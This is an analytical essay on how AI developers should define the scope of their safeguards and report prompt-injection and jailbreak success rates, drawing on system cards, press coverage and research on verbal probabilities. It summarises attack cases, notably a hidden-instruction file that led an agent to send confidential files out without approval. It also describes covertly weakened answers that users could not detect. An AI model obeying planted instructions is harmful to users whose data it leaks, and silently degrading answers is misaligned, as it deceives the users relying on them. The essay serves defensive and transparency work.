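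Anthropic causes many such refusals on purpose. It sets the classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the "safety margin", so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A wider margin catches more disguised harmful requests but blocks more honest ones. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the classifier yields material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Users who haven't heard of the margin could reasonably conclude that the classifier is badly made or that their question was dangerous.

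Anthropic also lists activities these classifiers do not cover, including scams without malware, cheating in games, solving captchas and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. The list is useful because many people would call some of these cybercrime. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of them and that it does not consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. A bank worried about scam messages would know that these classifiers don't cover them, but not whether other classifiers do.

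The bypass that Amazon reported can be classified in more than one way. Anthropic classed it as minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The July list places exploit development under high-risk dual use, and its exception for what other models can already do covers only finding vulnerabilities. The answer was a failure under that list, though probably a harmless one, since every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. A scope statement should specify whether the developer counts failures by the type of request or by how much the answer helps an attacker. If Anthropic had published this list at launch, nobody could have suspected that it wrote the categories to fit the incident.

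A scope statement also needs a date, because scope changes over time. One high-risk item covers vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so the category shrinks whenever a competitor's model improves. Anthropic deliberately narrowed the scope in biology with the August update that sharply cut fallbacks. It stopped trying to block everyday health questions but kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. A refusal to explain a blood test was therefore intended behaviour in July but a false positive a month later.

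### Where the safeguard runs

The same model can have different safeguards in different apps and interfaces. Consumers mostly use the developer's own app, while businesses often use the application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly to the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes what happens when a classifier blocks a request. In the apps, the system automatically switches to a weaker model from the Opus line and notifies the user. Through the API, the request fails by default, and the response includes a reason. A business can set up a fallback to another model, but without one, its customers may see an error message.

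Some protections exist only in the apps. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with both by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation there. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, such updates do not apply to the API. A company that used the API to build a homework helper for teenagers would therefore get the model without those changes, and would have to read both the card and that page to find out.

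In 2024, journalists found that several AI models gave wrong answers about voting when accessed through their APIs. Google and Meta replied that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accuracy, and Anthropic said that it would bring its election safeguards to its chatbot first. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that the journalists then put six questions to four consumer chatbots. Google's and Meta's gave safe stock answers. ChatGPT and Claude correctly said that Texas bars voters from wearing a candidate's campaign hat at the polls, which their API versions had got wrong, but they never sent users to voting websites as their makers had promised.

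The same argument came up again before the 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported tests of seven AI services by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and for Claude the rate was one in three. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

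If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Separate figures for the two interfaces would show whether it is. Even if Anthropic's explanation is correct, a voter who consults a newspaper's chatbot built on the API would be using the less protected version and would have no way of knowing. If developers list in advance which election safeguards run on which interfaces, testers can choose the right one, and developers can't wait until after a bad result to mention the difference.

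Anthropic ran its own test for the midterms, with more than 600 prompts. Its Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. The company concluded that users consistently get up-to-date information. But the test measured how often the models searched, and a model can search and still give the wrong deadline. A business that builds an app without a search tool would not have this safeguard.

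The scope should also specify languages. Gardner found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Safeguards that users cannot see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with developing the most advanced language models, for instance with designing the systems that train them. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the system card's original passage on this, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that passage, Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, and these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

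Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, but had not arranged to tell the people affected when the safeguard was applied. An engineer who received a poor design for a training system could not tell whether the question was unclear, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). They are probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but they would still have encountered the limits fairly often.

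In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objects that the silent limit misled users, and says he no longer feels able to trust the model for work on building models. Hidden safeguards tend to produce this kind of under-reliance, because people who know that some answers are deliberately weak, but not which ones, have reason to doubt every answer near the subject.

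Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On 11 June the company revised the system card to say that requests about developing advanced models would now go to an Opus model, as cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

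Anthropic's revised policy is the better compromise, because a developer can notify users when a classifier acts without revealing the details of what triggers it. The case for hiding limits entirely is reasonable, since a visible block lets someone trying to get around it learn at once whether a new wording has worked. But honest users can't report a false positive they can't see, so the developer loses their corrections and their trust. Hidden limits may also carry legal risk. The New Republic reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed that steering chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be consumer fraud.

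### Whether a list of gaps helps attackers

Developers may worry that if they list what a safeguard doesn't cover, attackers will go straight there. Software companies have faced this worry for years. Microsoft openly names the Windows features it does not commit to repairing, and explained that transparency clarifies how it assesses risk and sets expectations about what it will fix (Microsoft, 2018). In its July account, Anthropic cites the security community's long-standing view that responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

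That view depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws they learn about, and Anthropic notes that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws. Disclosure is still worthwhile where users can protect themselves. For example, an office that knows its email agent's classifier doesn't read text inside images can keep the agent away from scanned documents. The case for disclosure is weaker for misuse classifiers, because ordinary customers can do little with a list of their gaps. The benefit has to come from regulators, businesses and researchers who press for better protection.

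In most cases the developer can name the kind of gap without revealing how to exploit it. A bank that reads "these classifiers do not cover scams" knows to look for other protection, and a scammer learns little that a single request to the model wouldn't reveal. Publishing the exact wording of a prompt that defeats the malware classifier would give attackers a working method and be of no use to most customers. Anthropic's account lists categories of request but no successful jailbreak prompts, in keeping with this distinction. Its draft severity scale also rates a jailbreak as more serious when attackers can obtain the technique easily.

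Sometimes describing a type of gap almost explains how to exploit it, as when a developer discloses that a classifier ignores text in images. The developer should then ask how long a competent attacker would take to find the gap without help. If it would take an afternoon, secrecy mostly keeps customers from learning about the risk. If it would take months of specialist work and no fix is ready, the developer has good reason to delay publication and warn the affected businesses in confidence. Attack methods can also be worth publishing once other developers can learn from them. Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked defences against prompt injection, and then released the full set of over 370,000 prompts for research.

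### A template for the scope statement

The left column below is a form for the developer to fill in. The right column shows the form completed for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, based on Anthropic's published accounts.

| Fill in | Example |
|---|---|
| This statement covers [safeguard, model version, date]. | Cybersecurity classifiers, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| The safeguard should stop [whom] from [doing what]. | Any user from getting help with malware, sabotage, exploits or other prohibited and high-risk work |
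| It also blocks [harmless requests] on purpose, because [reason]. | Many low-risk security requests, because a wide margin catches more harmful ones |
| It does not cover [related threats]. For those, we use [other safeguard, or none]. | Scams without malware, captcha solving, theft from crypto wallets; separate classifiers block some of this group |
| It runs in [surfaces and languages] but not in [surfaces and languages]. | Runs in the apps and the API; languages not specified |
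| When it acts, the user sees [notice]. | Apps: a notice that another model has answered. API: a refusal with a reason |
| It [guarantees / makes more likely] that an attack fails. Behind it we have [other protection]. | Makes failure more likely; access controls, refusal training and later monitoring add protection |
| If someone gets past it, we will [response]. | Begin work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks |

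The line on what the safeguard does not cover needs the most thought. A developer can ask a few customers what they assume the safeguard does, then list each wrong answer by name instead of writing "other forms of misuse", which is accurate but useless. Microsoft similarly lists the parts of Windows that people mistake for security boundaries.

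## Turning test results into a risk figure

Once a developer has defined what a safeguard covers, it can report how often the safeguard fails, usually choosing from several figures. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension with new safeguards, and 8.0% with no safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on Gray Swan's benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. All four figures can be correct because they were measured under different conditions.

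### The choices behind an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. Before calculating it, the developer has to decide who attacks, how many times, through which part of the product, and with which safeguards running. The table below lists results from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's system cards as reported by VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

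| Model | Where the attack arrives | What the figure counts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Each attempt | Off / on | 8.0% / 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | A single attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding tool | A single attempt | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |
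| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Each attempt | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Apparently each attempt | Off / on | 3.7% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test | Each attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and tool use | At least one success in 15 attempts | On | 8.5% |

The chance that an attack succeeds can depend more on the surface, meaning the part of a product where the attack arrives, than on the choice of model. Even without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which seldom failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.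 An average across surfaces would therefore mislead almost every customer.

Turning on the safeguards makes the largest difference in the table. For Opus 4.8's browser agent, they cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. The lower figure applies to Claude in Chrome and to Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. VentureBeat warned that the model comes without those safeguards on the API, and advised buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them. If a company builds its own browser agent on the API and quotes 0.5% to its customers, it is giving them the figure for a different product.

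"Safeguards on" can also mean very different things. The first safeguards for Anthropic's browser extension reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Settings that aren't usually considered safeguards can affect the rate too. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 had a rate of 0.5% when it reasoned at length before acting and zero when it did not. The blogger paddo pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model. Testers who had examined only the main model would have missed all of them. Because a rate depends on the whole configuration, the developer should publish the configuration with it.

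The choice of attacker is harder to see in the final number. Some tests replay a fixed list of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack based on the model's responses. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported a robustness score of 0.963 for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with an adaptive program from Gray Swan and also ran a one-week contest that paid outsiders to break it. Because the attackers differed, a buyer can't tell which model is safer by comparing 0.963 with 31.5%.

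Fixed lists also tend to make the newest model look safer than it is. In its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that its older models scored worse partly because the prompts had been written to defeat them. The Gray Swan result for Astra may have the same bias. The attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release, so probably few or none were tailored to its weaknesses. An attacker who can study Astra may have a success rate above 8.5%.

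Harder tests can make progress look like decline. Without safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks was 8.0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but the two figures came from different tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work, and Opus 4.8 with professional attackers in 129 web environments kept out of training. On the second test, the rate fell from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. When developers change a test, they should also run the old model on the new test.

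A change in robustness can look small when reported as a success rate and large when reported as a failure rate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for the model before it, which looks like a drop of a few points. But its failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteen times as high. Reporting failures can also make an improvement look larger. Astra later scored 99.79% on OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, also a factor of eighteen. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Astra's failure rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, a factor of only three. The card would support both "eighteen times safer" and "three times safer", and a developer that published only the first would be selecting the more favourable evidence.

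The Gray Swan benchmark results at 15 attempts are probably the best current figures for comparing companies. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, compared with 8.5% for OpenAI's Astra. A buyer should confirm that both companies used the same attacks and comparable safeguards before concluding that Astra is four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. In September Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark, but the card's summary again gave no rate. Ten weeks later it released the next version (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When versions change this quickly, a figure that doesn't name the model version soon becomes useless.

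### What repeated attempts do to the rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, p was 4.7%. The formula gives a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula was close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, p was 17.8%. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate was still only 78.6% at the 200th.

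Opus 5 shows the same pattern at much lower rates. Its reported rate of 0.2% on one attempt would give 3.0% at 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding may explain some of the gap, but even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%, which is slightly too high.

The formula gives too high a figure because attempts are correlated. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are hard, and an attacker who has failed ten times in a hard one will probably fail the eleventh time too. For example, two products might each be tested in 100 scenarios. Against the first, each attempt has a 10% chance of success in any scenario. Against the second, attacks always succeed in ten scenarios and never in the other 90. With one attempt per scenario, the average success rate is 10% for both products. With ten attempts per scenario, attacks succeed at least once in about 65 scenarios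 against the first product, but still in only ten against the second.

Those products need different precautions. Customers of the second could be almost completely safe if the developer told them which ten situations to avoid, but customers of the first can only limit what the agent can do. A developer that publishes only the single-attempt rate hides this difference. If it publishes only the rate after many attempts, a customer who is likely to face a single stray attack can't tell how likely the safeguard is to stop it. OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results uses a good format because it gives the rates at one, ten and 15 attempts, though the text beside it gives only the rate at 15.

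Correlation can also work against the defender. The formula gives an upper limit when the attacker repeats attacks of the same quality against scenarios of varying difficulty. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be much better and the success rate can climb faster than the formula predicts. Promptfoo found a similar pattern when it tested jailbreaks on GPT-5.2. VentureBeat reported that the success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns of conversation.

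Per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can differ even within one small test. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 included ten attack attempts in each of 129 environments, or 1,290 in all, so a per-attempt rate of 0.5% means six or seven successes. A reader who sees only that rate can't tell whether attackers succeeded in one environment or as many as seven, which is anywhere from 0.8% to 5.4% of environments.

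The number of attempts in the headline figure should depend on how easily an attacker can repeat the attack. Anyone can send an agent 200 emails, so 200 is a reasonable number for an agent that reads a public inbox. The author of a web page that the agent visits once has far fewer chances. Developers can also limit attempts, for instance by blocking a sender after the classifier flags several messages, and should then test with that limit in place.

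The later figures are less certain than they look because they are based on few scenarios. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had 14 scenarios, the apparent benefit of the safeguards after 200 attempts is a difference of only three scenarios. Publishing the counts beside the percentages would let readers judge this uncertainty.

### What a result of zero means

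Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode is a pair of safeguards in products such as Cowork. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions by the agent. The test result is excellent, but it does not establish a failure rate of zero.

If attacks succeed in a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in n scenarios is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives about 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. For 129 scenarios it gives 2.3%, so a product that failed in 2.3% of such scenarios would still pass the whole test about one time in 20. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

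The risk figure here also depends on whether the unit is an attempt or a scenario. The Decoder gave rates without Auto Mode of 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. In a test of 129 scenarios, one failure is 0.78% and two are 1.55%, so 0.93% can't be a share of scenarios. It matches 12 failures in 1,290 attempts, which is the total if Anthropic again made ten attempts per scenario. The zero is then a result over 1,290 attempts, and the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.23% per attempt if the attempts were independent. Attempts in the same scenario are correlated, so that limit is too optimistic. It is safer to claim that fewer than about 2.3% of scenarios like these would produce a failure within ten attempts.

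The larger difficulty is that real attacks may not resemble the tested ones. The rule of three comes from sampling, where items drawn at random from a large batch are used to estimate how many of the rest are faulty. It works for light bulbs because the bulbs customers buy come from the same batch as the bulbs tested. Attackers, however, search for a technique that works and then use it repeatedly. Even if only one possible attack in a million would succeed, the success rate for someone who has found it may be close to 100%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind does little to solve this, because the next attack may be of a kind that nobody included.

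Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, researchers at PromptArmor planted a file with hidden instructions, disguised as a harmless "skill" document, in a folder that a user had connected to the agent. According to VentureBeat, the instructions made Claude send confidential files out through Anthropic's own API address, which the product's restrictions allowed, and nobody had to approve the transfer. The attack worked on both models that PromptArmor tried, including Opus 4.5. Users could have learned little about this risk from a low attack success rate on a set of web pages.

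A zero success rate for attacks may not last from one model to the next either. In February 2026, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding environment. In May, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding test, so a February claim that Claude was immune in coding tools would have been wrong within four months. The attacks may have been stronger in the later test, but the model may also have been weaker, since Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 4.7.

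A developer can still report a zero, as long as it also describes how narrow the test was. OpenAI did this well for a different kind of test, in which it planted two tempting targets around very difficult hacking problems to see whether Astra would attack them. Astra never did, but OpenAI explained that the test covered only two planted services in unusual conditions and provided limited evidence about other tasks. For prompt injection, a developer would similarly give the number of scenarios and the upper limit, name the kinds of attack, and add that new kinds may succeed.

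### From a test rate to a user's risk

In the medical standard's formula, all these rates correspond to P2, the chance of harm once an attack has reached the agent. A user's risk also depends on P1, the chance that an attack reaches the agent. The following example uses Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5% and invented figures for use and exposure.

Suppose someone runs 20 browser sessions a day, or 7,300 a year, and one session in 10,000 contains a single injection attempt. That person encounters an average of 0.73 attempts a year. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.73 × 0.005 = 0.00365 a year, or about one a year for every 270 such users. A million such users would experience about 3,650 successful attacks a year.

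Both results follow from the same rate, but they are useful for different decisions. A risk of one in 270 may be acceptable to a person who uses the agent to compare prices, while a regulator or the developer's incident team has to plan for ten successful attacks a day. The estimate also depends heavily on the exposure figure, which is invented.

| Sessions that meet an attack | One user's yearly risk | Successful attacks a year among a million users |
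|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 27 | 36,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 270 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 27,000 | 37 |

An error in the exposure estimate can easily outweigh a real improvement in the safeguard. Halving the attack success rate would halve every figure in the table, but moving from the second row to the first multiplies the risk by ten. The choice of configuration matters as much. If there is one attack in 10,000 sessions, a user with the same habits on an API product without safeguards would face the 31.5% success rate and have about a one in five chance of at least one successful attack in a year.

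Risk also varies between users, which an average doesn't show. A finance director whose address is public may receive many attempts from someone who has studied the company's software, while most people receive none. The relevant figure for the finance director is the attack success rate after 100 or 200 attempts by an adaptive attacker, not the average exposure of a million users.

Developers rarely publish exposure, partly because it is hard to measure. A developer can count the injections its classifiers flag, but it does not see most of the ones they miss, which are the ones that do the damage. The count would also include false alarms. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber real attacks by about ten to one. Exposure also changes, because attackers will write more injections as more people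 use browser agents. Developers may also withhold exposure figures to avoid bad publicity, since "3,650 successful attacks a year" would make an unwelcome headline even for a product with an excellent safeguard.

A developer that doesn't know exposure can't accurately state a user's yearly risk. It should report that "0.5% of attacks succeeded in our test" rather than "a 0.5% risk", which readers may take to mean that one session in 200 will go wrong. Under the invented exposure, that would overstate the risk by a factor of 10,000. Developers could also publish the rate at which their classifiers flag sessions, with an estimate of the false alarms, and update it every few months. Even a rough range would let a business estimate its risk from its own number of sessions. Businesses that log what their agents read can estimate exposure themselves. VentureBeat also advises businesses to run their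 own injection tests, since their prompts, permissions and data differ from the developer's.

### How the press reports the figures

Most people will learn of these rates from news articles, which seldom have room for the conditions. VentureBeat began its article on Opus 4.8 with the 31.5% rate and repeated it in a heading about Anthropic's browser agent being "hijacked". Both times it added that this was before safeguards engaged, but it gave the 0.5% rate with safeguards only much further down. The Decoder wrote in its headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, then explained in the article that the zero rate depended on Auto Mode. With safeguards on for both models, the rate fell from 0.5% to zero in a single generation. A reader of both headlines might think it fell from 31.5%, because VentureBeat used the rate without safeguards and The Decoder used the rate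 with them.

Qualitative statements get calmer press coverage than figures do. OpenAI's Atlas post contained no rate that could go in a headline, and eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) led with the company's security work and described the threat as ongoing. Google's claim of "increased resistance" for Gemini 3 was even less likely to draw an alarming headline.

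This penalises disclosure. A developer that publishes an unflattering rate gives its critics a number to quote, while a competitor that describes its safety only in words does not, even if its product is worse. VentureBeat recognised the problem and argued that the 31.5% counted in Anthropic's favour, because the other companies had published nothing comparable. It told security teams to treat any surface without a published rate as untested. If large buyers follow that advice, developers that publish no rates will lose sales, and the penalty may disappear in that market. Consumers don't send questionnaires to vendors, so the headline will probably still matter more to them. Regulators could remove much of the problem by requiring the same test from every developer.

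Until then, developers can at least put the caveat in the same sentence as the figure. In its November 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate, though a significant improvement, "still represents meaningful risk". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* included both the rate and the caveat, and also mentioned the adaptive attacker. One article proves little, but a journalist who copies such a sentence has to make an effort to remove the caveat. Anthropic was less careful with rounding, since its chart gave 1.4% but its text said 1%, which PYMNTS repeated.

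To guard against both kinds of headline, a summary should give the rates with and without safeguards in one sentence and say which users each rate applies to. For Opus 4.8 it might read: "In our test of 129 web environments, 0.5% of attacks succeeded with the safeguards in Claude in Chrome, and 31.5% succeeded without them, as on the API." A second sentence should give the rate for an attacker who keeps trying. For Opus 5, the summary should state the test's limits alongside the zero: "No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with Auto Mode on, but a test of this size can't rule out failures in about 2% of similar scenarios, and new kinds of attack may work." A journalist will probably shorten this for a headline to "no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios", which is still true.

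## Choosing numbers and words that readers understand

Developers have to report failure rates in words that people will read correctly. With safeguards on, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent. Research on medicine leaflets suggests that if a product manager simplified this to "attacks rarely succeed", the average reader would imagine a risk about twenty times as high.

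### What readers take "rare" to mean

For medicine leaflets, the European Commission defines a "rare" side effect as one with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a "common" one as between 1% and 10%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret these and similar words, or whether they prefer numbers. In the pooled results, people took "rare" to mean about 10% and "common" about 59%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so some people thought a rare event was more likely than others thought a common one was.

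Averages exaggerate the problem a little, because nobody can guess below zero and a few very high guesses pull the mean up. But two large studies, with 1,053 participants in total, also compared individual answers with the official definitions, and on average 70% of people got the meaning wrong.

A developer can therefore exaggerate its own safeguard's weakness by choosing a modest-sounding word. The pooled reading of "rare" is twenty times the measured 0.5%, and the readings of "unlikely" and "uncommon", at nearly 18%, are about 35 times as high. Readers who believe those figures may give up a safeguard that would have served them well. When failure rates are high, words can instead understate the risk. Attackers with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of scenarios even with safeguards on. "Attacks are possible" would understate that result, since the average reading of "possible"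 is 43%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which the same word covered anything from 17% to 89%.

Everyday language also has too few words for small risks. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies, about half of them with students, and calculated an average meaning for 35 expressions. The averages range from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and the studies differed significantly on 29 of the expressions. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) used these averages to train language models to hedge their answers to factual questions, and assigned "impossible" to every probability up to 10%. That may be adequate for trivia, but developers have published attack success rates of 0.5%, 3.7% and 8.5%, and all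 three would be "impossible" on this scale.

Readers may still misinterpret a developer's terms even if the developer defines them and uses them consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that reviews suggest each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but one person may mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Professional scales conflict too. The US intelligence agencies' guidelines, used in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, while the UN's climate panel defines it as less than 10%. A security manager who used to work in intelligence could apply the agencies' scale to a term the developer had defined differently.

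The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words, but findings conflict on the direction. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the consequence was worse. Andreadis and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, with people interpreting "rare" as 10% on average for severe events and 14% for mild ones. A developer therefore can't predict whether readers will take "rarely" to mean a higher or lower probability when it describes stolen money instead of a misfiled email.

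### Putting the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses seven probability terms with official meanings. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the public understands them. The researchers gave 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, 13 sentences each, adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants used a slider to show the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values it could mean.

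One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the panel's range or a narrower one. The table below compares the median answers of people who saw a range in the sentence with those of people who did not.

| Term | Official meaning | Median without a range | Median with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
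| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range, adding "very" to "unlikely" did not change participants' median estimate. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding the ranges reduced the share of answers outside the official meanings from 53% to 41%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but many people still gave wrong answers with the range in front of them. The sentences may have caused some of the difficulty, because three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not". A developer can avoid that problem by never writing that a safeguard is "unlikely not to" do something.

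The table of definitions helped much less. Excluding the easiest term, people who could open the table gave a range that fully matched the official one 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for people who had no definitions. A help page explaining what a company means by "low risk" would probably help as little, even among the few people who open it.

These results hold beyond one American campus. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Everywhere, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numerical ranges beside the words helped. According to Fordham University, more than 11,000 volunteers took part, most of them read "very likely" as roughly 70%, and the ranges doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.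 The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that the whole literature criticises using such words alone.

Another remedy is to choose words based on how the public already uses them. Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty* describes a word list that Emily Ho and colleagues built from citizens' survey answers. The list made interpretations 63% more consistent in the United Kingdom and 100% more consistent in Australia. A developer could run a similar survey, but it would still need to give numbers for rates below a few per cent, because everyday language barely distinguishes between them.

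In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower answers. The spread they allowed for "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. Readers notice how precise a claim is, so a developer should make the range as narrow as its tests justify. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which justifies a range of 0% to about 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed.

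Budescu, Broomell and Por also advise authors to define the event as precisely as they can. Their participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the vague phrase "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences may explain this. "A successful attack" is also vague, because it could mean that the agent read a hidden instruction, began to follow it, or sent the data to a stranger.

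Words with similar numerical meanings can still lead readers to different conclusions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), British participants looked at a graph of projected sea levels and completed a sentence about how far the sea might rise. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 19% chance and "there is a small probability" to mean a 15% chance. Yet 61% of those who completed the "unlikely" sentence chose a rise outside the projected range, compared with 21% for "a small probability". Across the paper's eight experiments with 4,150 people, negative terms such as "unlikely" also made readers think that scientists agreed less.

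"It is unlikely that an attack will succeed" may therefore make people think of something that experts don't really expect. The developer counted successful attacks in its own test, so "there is a small chance that an attack will succeed" is closer to what it knows. The effect may not be as large for browser agents as for sea levels, but the wording is easy to change.

### One result written several ways

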